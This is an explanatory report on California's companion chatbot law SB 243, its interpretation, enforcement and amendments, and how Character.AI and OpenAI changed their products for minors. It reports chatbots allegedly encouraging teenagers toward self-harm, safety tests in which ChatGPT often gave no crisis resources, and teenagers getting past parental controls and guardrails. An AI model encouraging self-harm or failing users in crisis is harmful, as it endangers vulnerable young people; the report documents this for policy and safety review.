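# California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, since January 2026: compliance, amendment and federal preemption

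## What does SB 243 require, and how were companies told to comply?

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can act as a friend, partner or confidant. It took effect on January 1, 2026. A company that offers such a chatbot in California must tell users who might mistake it for a human that it is AI, keep a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and take extra precautions with users it knows to be under 18. New York's law on AI companions took effect two months earlier. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), identified California's law as the first with protections tailored to minors. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), described it as the first state chatbot law to give injured people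 an express right to sue.

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, wrote the bill with Senator Becker in response to the suicide of Sewell Setzer III in 2024. Setzer, who was 14 and lived in Florida, had become closely attached to a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the company, and she testified for the bill at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot ChatGPT had encouraged him. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine's death. The bill passed in September, by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025.

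SB 243 as passed was much narrower than the draft that the Assembly Committee on Judiciary examined in *Companion Chatbots* (2025) that July. The draft would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or pushing them to use the product more. It would also have required independent audits and a reminder to every user at least every three hours. Amendments on September 4 dropped the audits and limited the reminders to known minors. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support over these amendments.

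### The duties

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the act, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Human-like features and an ability to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions are its two illustrations of that capability. Three kinds of product fall outside the definition:

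- bots "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
- video-game bots that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

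The duties fall on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California.

An operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it is human. For adults, the disclosure rule requires nothing else and sets no interval for repeating the notice.

An operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses any of these, the operator must refer that user to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. It must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Beyond the referral, the statute prescribes almost nothing about what a protocol has to contain. The Electronic Frontier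 Foundation, a civil liberties group that opposed the bill, objected that this left companies unable to tell in advance what would be legally sufficient.

Toward a user the operator "knows is a minor", three further duties apply. The operator must disclose that the user is interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be fooled. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation it must, by default, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. And it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct, or from directly stating that the minor should engage in such conduct. Sexually explicit text that does neither is outside that rule. (Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, deletes all three duties and substitutes a longer set.)

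Companies must also disclose to users of all ages that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. Gunderson Dettmer, in *California SB 243*, advised putting this disclosure in a banner or pop-up rather than in the standard terms, where few people would read it.

Operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on July 1, 2027. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the operator issued "in the preceding calendar year", its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, and its protocols for stopping the chatbot from engaging with the subject. The reports must not include personal information, and the office will post data from them online. The first count will cover 2026, so an operator that did not track referrals from January 2026 would have no reliable figure to file.

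The July draft would instead have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. The Judiciary Committee warned that this might conflict with *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked a California law requiring social media companies to report on how they moderate contentious speech. The only figure the final text requires is the number of referral notices the operator issued. That requirement is probably easier to defend in court, but it reveals much less about what happens in the conversations.

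### Which chatbots, and whose

Lawyers disagreed about whether the law covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. ZwillGen, in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), thought it presumably covers most of them, because users can prompt a general model to behave like a companion and the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended. Bass, Berry & Sims likewise told clients that, unless an exception applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it. Perkins Coie, in *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*, described the category more narrowly, as chatbots "designed to engage users in ways that can meet social or emotional needs", but acknowledged that the line between these and other chatbots may blur as products take on more uses.

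The law's wording supports ZwillGen's reading. California's definition of a companion chatbot does not contain the word "designed". *Analyzing the New AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (Nalaschi, 2026) compares it with New York's law, which covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained relationship and exempts those "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. California's legislators had New York's wording available and chose "capable" instead. The industry group TechNet read the bill the same way as ZwillGen. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), it objected that the definition still included general-purpose models and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock interview is meeting a social need.

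Legislative staff have been inconsistent about whether ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are companion chatbots. Their 2025 analyses contrasted the two with companion products such as Replika and Character.AI. But *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis of a follow-up bill, states that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". A court might consult these analyses but is not bound by them.

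The words "used only for" also make it unclear which ordinary business bots are exempt. Crowell & Moring, in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), pointed out that a bot used mainly for customer service may still do other things. Its examples were shopping assistants that remember preferences, bank bots that help customers manage stress, and "study buddy" bots on education sites. Gunderson Dettmer went further and wrote that customer-service bots that recall earlier conversations or adapt their tone to a user "will be regulated". That looks overstated, because a bot that only handles complaints still seems to fit the exception even if it remembers a customer's last complaint. The Future of Privacy Forum left the question open, noting that the answer could depend on whether repeated customer contacts amount to a "sustained" relationship.

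There was no real dispute that SB 243 covers companies that build on someone else's model. Gunderson Dettmer told clients that a business offering a companion chatbot built on ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is itself the operator and cannot delegate its obligations to the model's supplier. Bass, Berry & Sims took the same position. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) described the law as applying to "anyone who makes available" a companion chatbot to a California user. A small app developer therefore has the same duties as a large AI laboratory, and needs its supplier's cooperation to meet some of them.

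### When an operator "knows"

The three duties toward minors apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, and the statute doesn't define "knows". Epstein Becker Green, in *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, observed that the statute also gives operators no method for finding out a user's age. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge (being aware of a fact) from constructive knowledge (having enough information that one should have been aware of it). A company with a user's birth date on file has actual knowledge of the user's age, while a company whose user keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework may have only constructive knowledge.

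Gunderson Dettmer took the stricter view that an operator knows a user is under 18 if it "reasonably should be aware" of it. It recommended age verification and parental consent at registration, with proof of legal age where appropriate. The Tech Oversight Project read "knows" as requiring actual knowledge, and abandoned the bill partly because, it argued, operators can easily ignore such a standard. ZwillGen called the matter unclear and suggested a middle course, in which operators plan for chat histories that clearly indicate age and apply the protections for minors accordingly. Nalaschi gave the lightest advice, which was for businesses to check whether they track users' ages and, if they do, to match their notices to what they know.

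Later documents do not settle whether "knows" in SB 243 requires actual knowledge or also covers what an operator should have known. In 2026 Padilla introduced SB 300, which among other changes would replace "knows" with "actual knowledge". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) described this as an expansion of the law's protections, while the Assembly's privacy committee called it a clarification. In a letter of support, California pediatricians praised the bill for establishing a constructive knowledge standard, which is more or less the opposite of its wording. Actual knowledge is the more likely reading, because it is the plain sense of "knows" and the legislature could have added "or should know" but did not. A cautious operator would still want to avoid litigating the question.

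Another California statute, AB 1043, partly answers the question by requiring operating systems and app stores to collect users' ages and pass an age range to apps that request it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a developer that receives this signal is treated as having actual knowledge of the user's age range in every version of its product, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. ZwillGen noted a gap for people who use a chatbot only through a browser, since web apps need not request the signal. It also noted that a developer with "clear and convincing" internal information that the signal is wrong must go by that information instead.

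ZwillGen's advice on chat histories is the closest guidance on age prediction, in which a model estimates from account and usage data whether someone is under 18, but it does not mention predictions specifically. Under Gunderson Dettmer's test, a flag marking an account as probably a minor's would almost certainly count, because it gives the operator reason to be aware. Under an actual-knowledge test, the operator could argue that a probability is not knowledge, but that argument is weaker once the operator has acted on the flag, for instance by moving the account to teenage settings. A court might use the standard in the AB 1043 override, under which a confident prediction backed by other evidence would count and a marginal score would not, but SB 243 does not require it to.

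### "Evidence-based methods"

Operators must "use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". ZwillGen inferred that simple keyword filters will not meet this requirement. The Davis Polk lawyers Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd (2026), in *SB 243*, did not rule out such filters. They observed that the statute offers no guidance on suitable methods and advised companies to document the evidence their protocols rely on. The Future of Privacy Forum added that the statute does not define "suicidal ideation" either, so developers must decide for themselves which remarks count.

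The requirement is in the section on annual reports, but those reports must include only a count of referrals, not a measurement of suicidal ideation. The July draft did require that measurement, so the requirement would have had a clear purpose there. In the enacted law, it reads most naturally as a standard for the detection system that triggers a referral, and most of the lawyers treat it that way.

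No method clearly meets that standard. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's later analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, identified no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. It described pilot studies in which language models responded well to users who stated their intention outright but inconsistently to those who hinted at it. In one test, a chatbot treated a vague remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Such failures also distort the annual reports, because a system that misses half the users at risk will report fewer referrals than one that catches them all, and may look safer.

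Better detection also reduces users' privacy, because an operator has to analyze conversations, and perhaps keep them, to infer a user's state of mind. Hanson noted that laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act heavily restrict the processing of inferred health data. Lisson and colleagues' advice to keep a record of the supporting evidence is modest, but it may be the most an operator can safely do until a court or the legislature sets a standard.

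### The compliance checklist

Much of the remaining advice was ordinary compliance work, and the firms mostly agreed on it.

- **Scope.** Companies should review every consumer-facing chatbot, including those marketed for something other than companionship. Crowell & Moring suggested either limiting what a bot can do or documenting that its primary purpose is customer service. Limiting it is the safer choice, because the exception covers bots used *only* for such purposes.
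- **Notices.** The Skadden lawyers Levi, McTigue and Slawe, in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, advised considering the AI notice even where most users would realize they were not talking to a person. It costs little and removes an argument about what a reasonable person would think.
- **Reminders.** Gunderson Dettmer stressed that the three-hour clock runs separately for each minor. Nalaschi recommended testing that notices actually appear.
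- **Suppliers.** Bass, Berry & Sims told businesses to revisit vendor contracts so that they require compliance, allow monitoring and give access to the details of the safety protocol.
- **Records.** The same firm advised fixing a standard definition of "referral" and keeping an audit trail. Without one, an operator that shows a hotline number three times in a conversation could count one referral or three.

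Compliance advice differed most in practice on how to determine users' ages. Gunderson Dettmer's approach has users verify their age at registration, while Nalaschi's has the company check its existing records. An operator would build a very different product depending on which approach it followed.

### Who can sue, and for how much

SB 243 relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" may sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Some published guidance describes these remedies inaccurately or incompletely. Bass, Berry & Sims described "civil penalties of up to $1,000", but the $1,000 is a minimum, and it is paid to the injured person as damages. Perkins Coie mentioned actual damages but left out the $1,000 alternative. The statute names no regulator, and although the Office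 of Suicide Prevention receives and publishes reports, the statute gives it no power to punish anyone.

Suppose a 15-year-old, whose age the operator has on file, chats with a companion chatbot for seven hours without a break and never sees a reminder. Reminders were due by the third hour and again by the sixth, so the operator omitted two. If each omission is a violation, the statutory damages are 2 × $1,000 = $2,000, or $20 million for 10,000 such users, before attorney's fees. A user who could prove larger losses, such as the cost of treatment, would recover those instead.

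The statute does not specify how to count violations. A court could treat the seven-hour conversation as a single failure to run the reminder system, which would halve the figures to $1,000 and $10 million. The requirement of injury in fact matters more. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, analyzing the same phrase in the July draft, said that it requires concrete harm, actual or imminent, and that a user could not sue merely because a notice failed to appear. Its examples of qualifying harm were self-harm and a worsened mental health condition. This is compatible with ZwillGen's point that plaintiffs need not prove monetary loss, since psychological injury also qualifies. The plaintiff must also show that the violation caused the harm, and it will often be hard to prove that a break reminder would have prevented it.

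If only one in a hundred of the 10,000 users could show such an injury, the $20 million would shrink to $200,000. The committee assumed that anyone with a valid claim would probably have actual damages well above $1,000, so the statutory minimum would rarely matter. Defense lawyers were more concerned. Crowell & Moring warned of class actions, and *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026), a Troutman Amin commentary in the National Law Review, predicted extensive litigation over what counts as an injury in fact.

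Public prosecutors can very probably sue too, under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as one. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 17206* allows the Attorney General, district attorneys and certain other local government lawyers to seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. An operator might argue that the legislature chose private suits as the only means of enforcing SB 243, but that is hard to sustain because the statute expressly makes its duties and remedies "cumulative" to those under other laws. Gunderson Dettmer warned that plaintiffs may combine claims under SB 243 and the Unfair Competition Law, and that executives who personally take part in a violation could then be liable themselves.

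This route could be more dangerous for operators than private lawsuits. A prosecutor seeking penalties does not have to show that a user was injured, a requirement that may defeat most private claims over missed reminders. In the example above, two omissions for each of 10,000 minors would expose the operator to penalties of up to $50 million, though a court could set the penalty far lower.

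## What did Character.AI, OpenAI and other operators change, and does it work?

Character.AI and OpenAI have both gone further than SB 243, which lets minors use companion chatbots and does not require operators to find out users' ages. Character.AI stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters in November 2025, and OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. Outside testers have found that ChatGPT reliably refuses sexual roleplay with teenagers, but that its crisis referrals, alerts to parents and age estimates often fail.

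### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

Character.AI hosts chatbot characters that its users create. On October 29, 2025, sixteen days after Governor Newsom signed SB 243, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat (free conversation with a character) for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, minors would get two hours a day at first and progressively less over time, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). They could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*. A guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ban as applying from November 25.

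Character.AI planned to identify minors by combining an in-house age tool with outside services such as Persona, an identity-verification firm. TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025) reported that face scans and government ID would be the fallback. Child safety advocates praised the ban on under-18s, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described doubts about the age checks. The ban depends on their accuracy, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult keeps full access.

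In January 2026 Character.AI settled several lawsuits that accused its chatbots of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. On October 12 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which allows a company to sell its assets under court supervision. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces the court notice for case 26-11603. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", without mentioning SB 243 or the loss of teenage users.

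The sale led to a dispute over users' conversations. The U.S. Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on selling user data, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's standard sale contract included none of the nine conditions the states had set for handling the data.

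In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app and its data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Rijo reported that the price was $10 million and that the deal depended on moving chats to the buyer without further consent from users. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge made the company name the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. By then 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale. They said the data included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. That figure means the company still held many children's conversations a year after the ban, but it doesn't show that the ban failed, since minors could keep accounts for other features.

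Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the price as over $32 million in cash and other consideration; The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million. Adults' chat histories will move to the buyer so they can keep using their accounts. Under-18 users' accounts and data will not, but the company can hold back only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors. The sale still needs court approval, and the judge has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

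If the sale closes, the new owner will be the operator under SB 243 and will owe Californian users the same duties. It may not be liable for past violations, because Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. A user harmed in 2026 might therefore have to claim against the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors, rather than against the buyer.

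### How ChatGPT identifies and protects teenagers

OpenAI added its protections in stages, starting with parental controls on September 29, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and teenager can link their accounts after either invites the other. Linking turns on filters for graphic content, dangerous viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn these filters off. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, disable voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. They cannot read the conversations. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, and the parent is notified if the teenager does.

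OpenAI also sends safety alerts to parents with linked accounts. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification. In July 2026 OpenAI extended the alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. These alerts alone would not satisfy SB 243, which requires the operator to refer the *user* to a crisis service.

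Parental controls protect only teenagers whose parents set them up. On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began adding age prediction to its consumer plans. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the system's signals as the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user discusses. If the system cannot confidently estimate a user's age, it applies the teenage settings.

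A flagged user keeps the account, with the content filters, some feature limits and no advertising. OpenAI also emails the user and prompts them to verify their age. An adult can appeal through Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona confirms the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teenage settings and stops running age prediction on the account.

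On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and settings that it applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also promised break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, tools to discourage students from simply copying answers, and parental alerts about eating disorders. Under OpenAI's current rules for the model, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

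The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age-prediction system at times mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, the only error rate available. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would put about 12 million minors on adult settings. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported the opposite error, with some adults stuck in the teenage mode. OpenAI can reduce one kind of error by changing how readily the system classifies users as minors, but this increases the other kind unless the model itself improves.

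### Tests by researchers posing as minors

The most detailed test of these measures is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The nonprofit, which reviews technology for families and had advised OpenAI on parental controls, ran about 2,000 prompts on teenage accounts before the August launch and about 2,000 after it. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers ran those prompts in both periods on accounts for supposed 13-year-olds that were linked to a parent's account.

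| Share of ChatGPT's responses | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "call 911" | 88% | 78% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
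| Named a hotline, depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Named a hotline, substance-use prompts only | 4% | 58% |

Hotline referrals fell by about 20 across 201 prompts, which is probably a real change. Responses with any resource fell by about six, which could easily be chance. The teenage mode may not have caused either drop, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods. Common Sense Media acknowledged this, and also that it had not measured how often its scorers agreed.

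The suicide and self-harm results come closest to testing SB 243's referral duty. After the launch, 23% of responses to those prompts named no hotline and 12% gave no resource of any kind. These figures aren't violation rates, because some prompts in the wider set concerned a friend in danger and the statute doesn't specify whether one referral is enough for a whole conversation. Still, a product that fails to give any resource that often is not dependable.

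ChatGPT did better on other measures. It refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in both periods and generally gave no instructions for self-harm. Clinical reviewers judged much of its advice sound. But after the launch it almost stopped asking safety questions, such as whether a user had taken anything. Among responses to prompts that warranted a referral, the share containing a question fell from virtually all to 13%.

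To check parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new free accounts, linked them to parents, and posed as four teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit about the crisis from the start, but no parent received an alert. In the longer mental health tests, the parents of two accounts received four alerts in total. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the topic.

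Common Sense Media's test doesn't quite establish its conclusion that alerts depend more on weeks of troubling conversation than on the severity of any one message. OpenAI told the group that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long, though others had and still produced no alerts. The accounts that triggered alerts were also paid, while the new ones were free, so their history was not the only difference. Either way, a teenager's first explicit message about suicide may produce no warning to parents. *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* (Nelson, 2026) reports an earlier test, run after parental controls were introduced but before ChatGPT for Teens, that also failed to trigger any alert. It deserves less weight because its publisher, BrightCanary, sells monitoring software to parents.

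Age prediction did even worse. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, with mentions of middle school, locker combinations and puberty. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage settings, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT repeated that age in its replies. A week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, so the test does not measure how many minors OpenAI misses overall. But it bears on when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, because a company whose chatbot had correctly stated that a user was 13 would have trouble arguing that it had no warning.

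The testers also saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch. Both appeared in chats of more than 150 messages, and none appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats. SB 243 requires three-hour reminders for known minors in California, and the testers used teenage accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. If ChatGPT falls under the law, the result suggests a possible violation. OpenAI could argue that each new chat restarts the clock, but then a teenager who opened a new chat for every topic could talk all day without a reminder.

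Teenagers can also get around the safeguards. Consumer Reports noted that they can open a second account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. Common Sense Media's testers bypassed the hours a parent had blocked by changing the device's time zone.

Older tests are useful mainly as a baseline. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* covered research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate from before OpenAI introduced parental controls, which found that a savvy teenager could get past ChatGPT's guardrails. Common Sense Media (2025) tested several leading chatbots in November 2025, after those controls were introduced but before SB 243 took effect, and found that they often handled a single clear message well but got worse over long conversations. Its separate assessment of Meta AI, from August 2025, found that Meta's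 safety systems regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis and missed clear signs of self-harm. That was before Newsom signed SB 243, so it cannot show whether the law has improved Meta's product.

### Did SB 243 cause the changes?

OpenAI's parental controls were mostly not a response to SB 243. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) previewed them on September 2, 2025, soon after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, and the company launched them two weeks before Newsom signed the bill. OpenAI said that the work was already under way and that it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The prospect of legislation may have played some part, since SB 243 was close to passing at the time.

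Character.AI announced its ban sixteen days after SB 243 was signed, which makes a link more plausible, but the company was under much heavier pressure from elsewhere. Removing minors from open-ended chat would have left it little need for three-hour reminders, but reminders cost little, and a company that wanted only to comply with the law would hardly have given up its teenage chat business to avoid them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. On October 28, the day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits, and TechBriefly's account of the company's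 reasons cited regulators and parents.

SB 243 is an even less likely explanation for age prediction. The law's duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows, so a company that wanted to limit its obligations would avoid learning users' ages. OpenAI had a commercial reason to learn them. Its January announcement said that age prediction would let it "treat adults like adults", and it was then planning an erotic mode for adults, which it postponed indefinitely in March. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens while facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people, ABC13 Houston reported. The product's break reminders and AI cues closely resemble what SB 243 requires, but OpenAI presented them as support for healthy habits and did not mention the law in either announcement.

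SB 243 therefore probably had little influence on the biggest changes. The most important lawsuits at the time did not depend on it either. Megan Garcia and the Raines both sued before the law existed, and Character.AI settled with several families within days of the law taking effect.

A researcher who posed as a 13-year-old in these tests cannot sue under SB 243, having suffered no injury. But a public prosecutor, or a family whose child was harmed, could use the results in a future case to show that a safeguard was known to be unreliable.

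## How has California changed the law since January 2026?

California has enacted one change to SB 243. Adam's Law (SB 1119), which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, replaces the three duties toward known minors with a much longer set of child-safety duties. It takes effect in stages from January 2027, so as of December 2026 SB 243 still applies as originally passed. Two other bills, SB 300 and AB 2023, stalled before a final vote.

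### From a veto to Adam's Law

Adam's Law grew out of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behavior. This included encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexually explicit interactions and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of the child's safety. Industry opponents argued that no general-purpose model could meet that standard, so companies would have to exclude minors altogether. Newsom largely agreed, and warned in his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), that the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He promised to work on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

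OpenAI meanwhile proposed a California ballot initiative with its own chatbot rules. Senator Padilla objected that it borrowed SB 243's language while making that law much harder to strengthen. Any further chatbot protections would have needed a two-thirds vote in both houses, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*. Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, had a competing initiative. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI had merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the merger surprising because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored.

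The merged measure did not reach the voters. A coalition of child safety and civil society groups criticized it in an open letter in March, and the advocacy group Children Now argued that it was full of loopholes and hard to enforce. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then put it on hold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), legislators built on the measure's framework in two parallel bills, Padilla's SB 1119 and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks.

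On August 30, the Senate moved AB 2023 to its inactive file at Padilla's request (CalMatters, *AB 2023*, 2026). That left SB 1119 as the joint bill of all three legislators. It passed the next day, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. The bill is named for Adam Raine.

Late amendments had weakened the bill. Summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show that an earlier version required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and let families seek punitive damages. The final version does neither. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, citing Politico, reported that amendments made on the Friday before the vote narrowed families' ability to sue, and that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that they spoke directly. Whether OpenAI influenced the amendments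 is unknown.

### SB 300 and strict liability

SB 300 was a much shorter bill, aimed mainly at SB 243's rule on sexually explicit material and minors. It made two changes to that rule, shown in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026):

- The duty to "institute reasonable measures to prevent" the material became a duty to "prevent" it.
- The ban on producing "visual" material became a ban on "producing or facilitating the exchange of" material, which would have covered text as well as images.

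TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected mostly to the first change. They argued that it would create "a de facto strict liability regime", in which an operator would be liable however careful it had been. A single explicit output could lead to a lawsuit, even though language models are probabilistic and no safeguard catches everything. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy replied that it "isn't good enough" for companies to say they made reasonable efforts (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *State Senate Advances Legislation Strengthening California's Landmark Protections for Children*).

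The industry groups were right that the wording would have made operators liable regardless of the measures they took. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) agreed, but added that if this exposed operators to significant liability, it raised questions about whether their products were safe for minors. A private plaintiff would still have needed to show an injury. The disagreement was over who should bear the cost when a child is harmed despite reasonable precautions.

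It was unclear whether SB 300 used actual or constructive knowledge because the bill's official summary refers to "constructive knowledge" while its operative text refers to "actual knowledge". Only the operative text would have become law. The pediatricians who praised a constructive knowledge standard were probably relying on the summary. The actual knowledge wording also fits Padilla's stated aim of aligning SB 243 with AB 1043, the law on age signals from devices, which uses the same standard.

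The Senate passed SB 300 by 38 votes to 0. On August 30 the Assembly moved it to the inactive file at the request of Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, and it died when the two-year session ended in November. By then it would have had little effect, because Adam's Law deletes the paragraph that SB 300 would have rewritten. Adam's Law goes back to requiring "reasonable measures" instead of imposing strict liability, which the industry had opposed.

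### Finding out who is a child

SB 243 protects minors only if the operator "knows" their age. Adam's Law drops that condition and requires operators either to determine each user's age or to apply the protections for children to everyone, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

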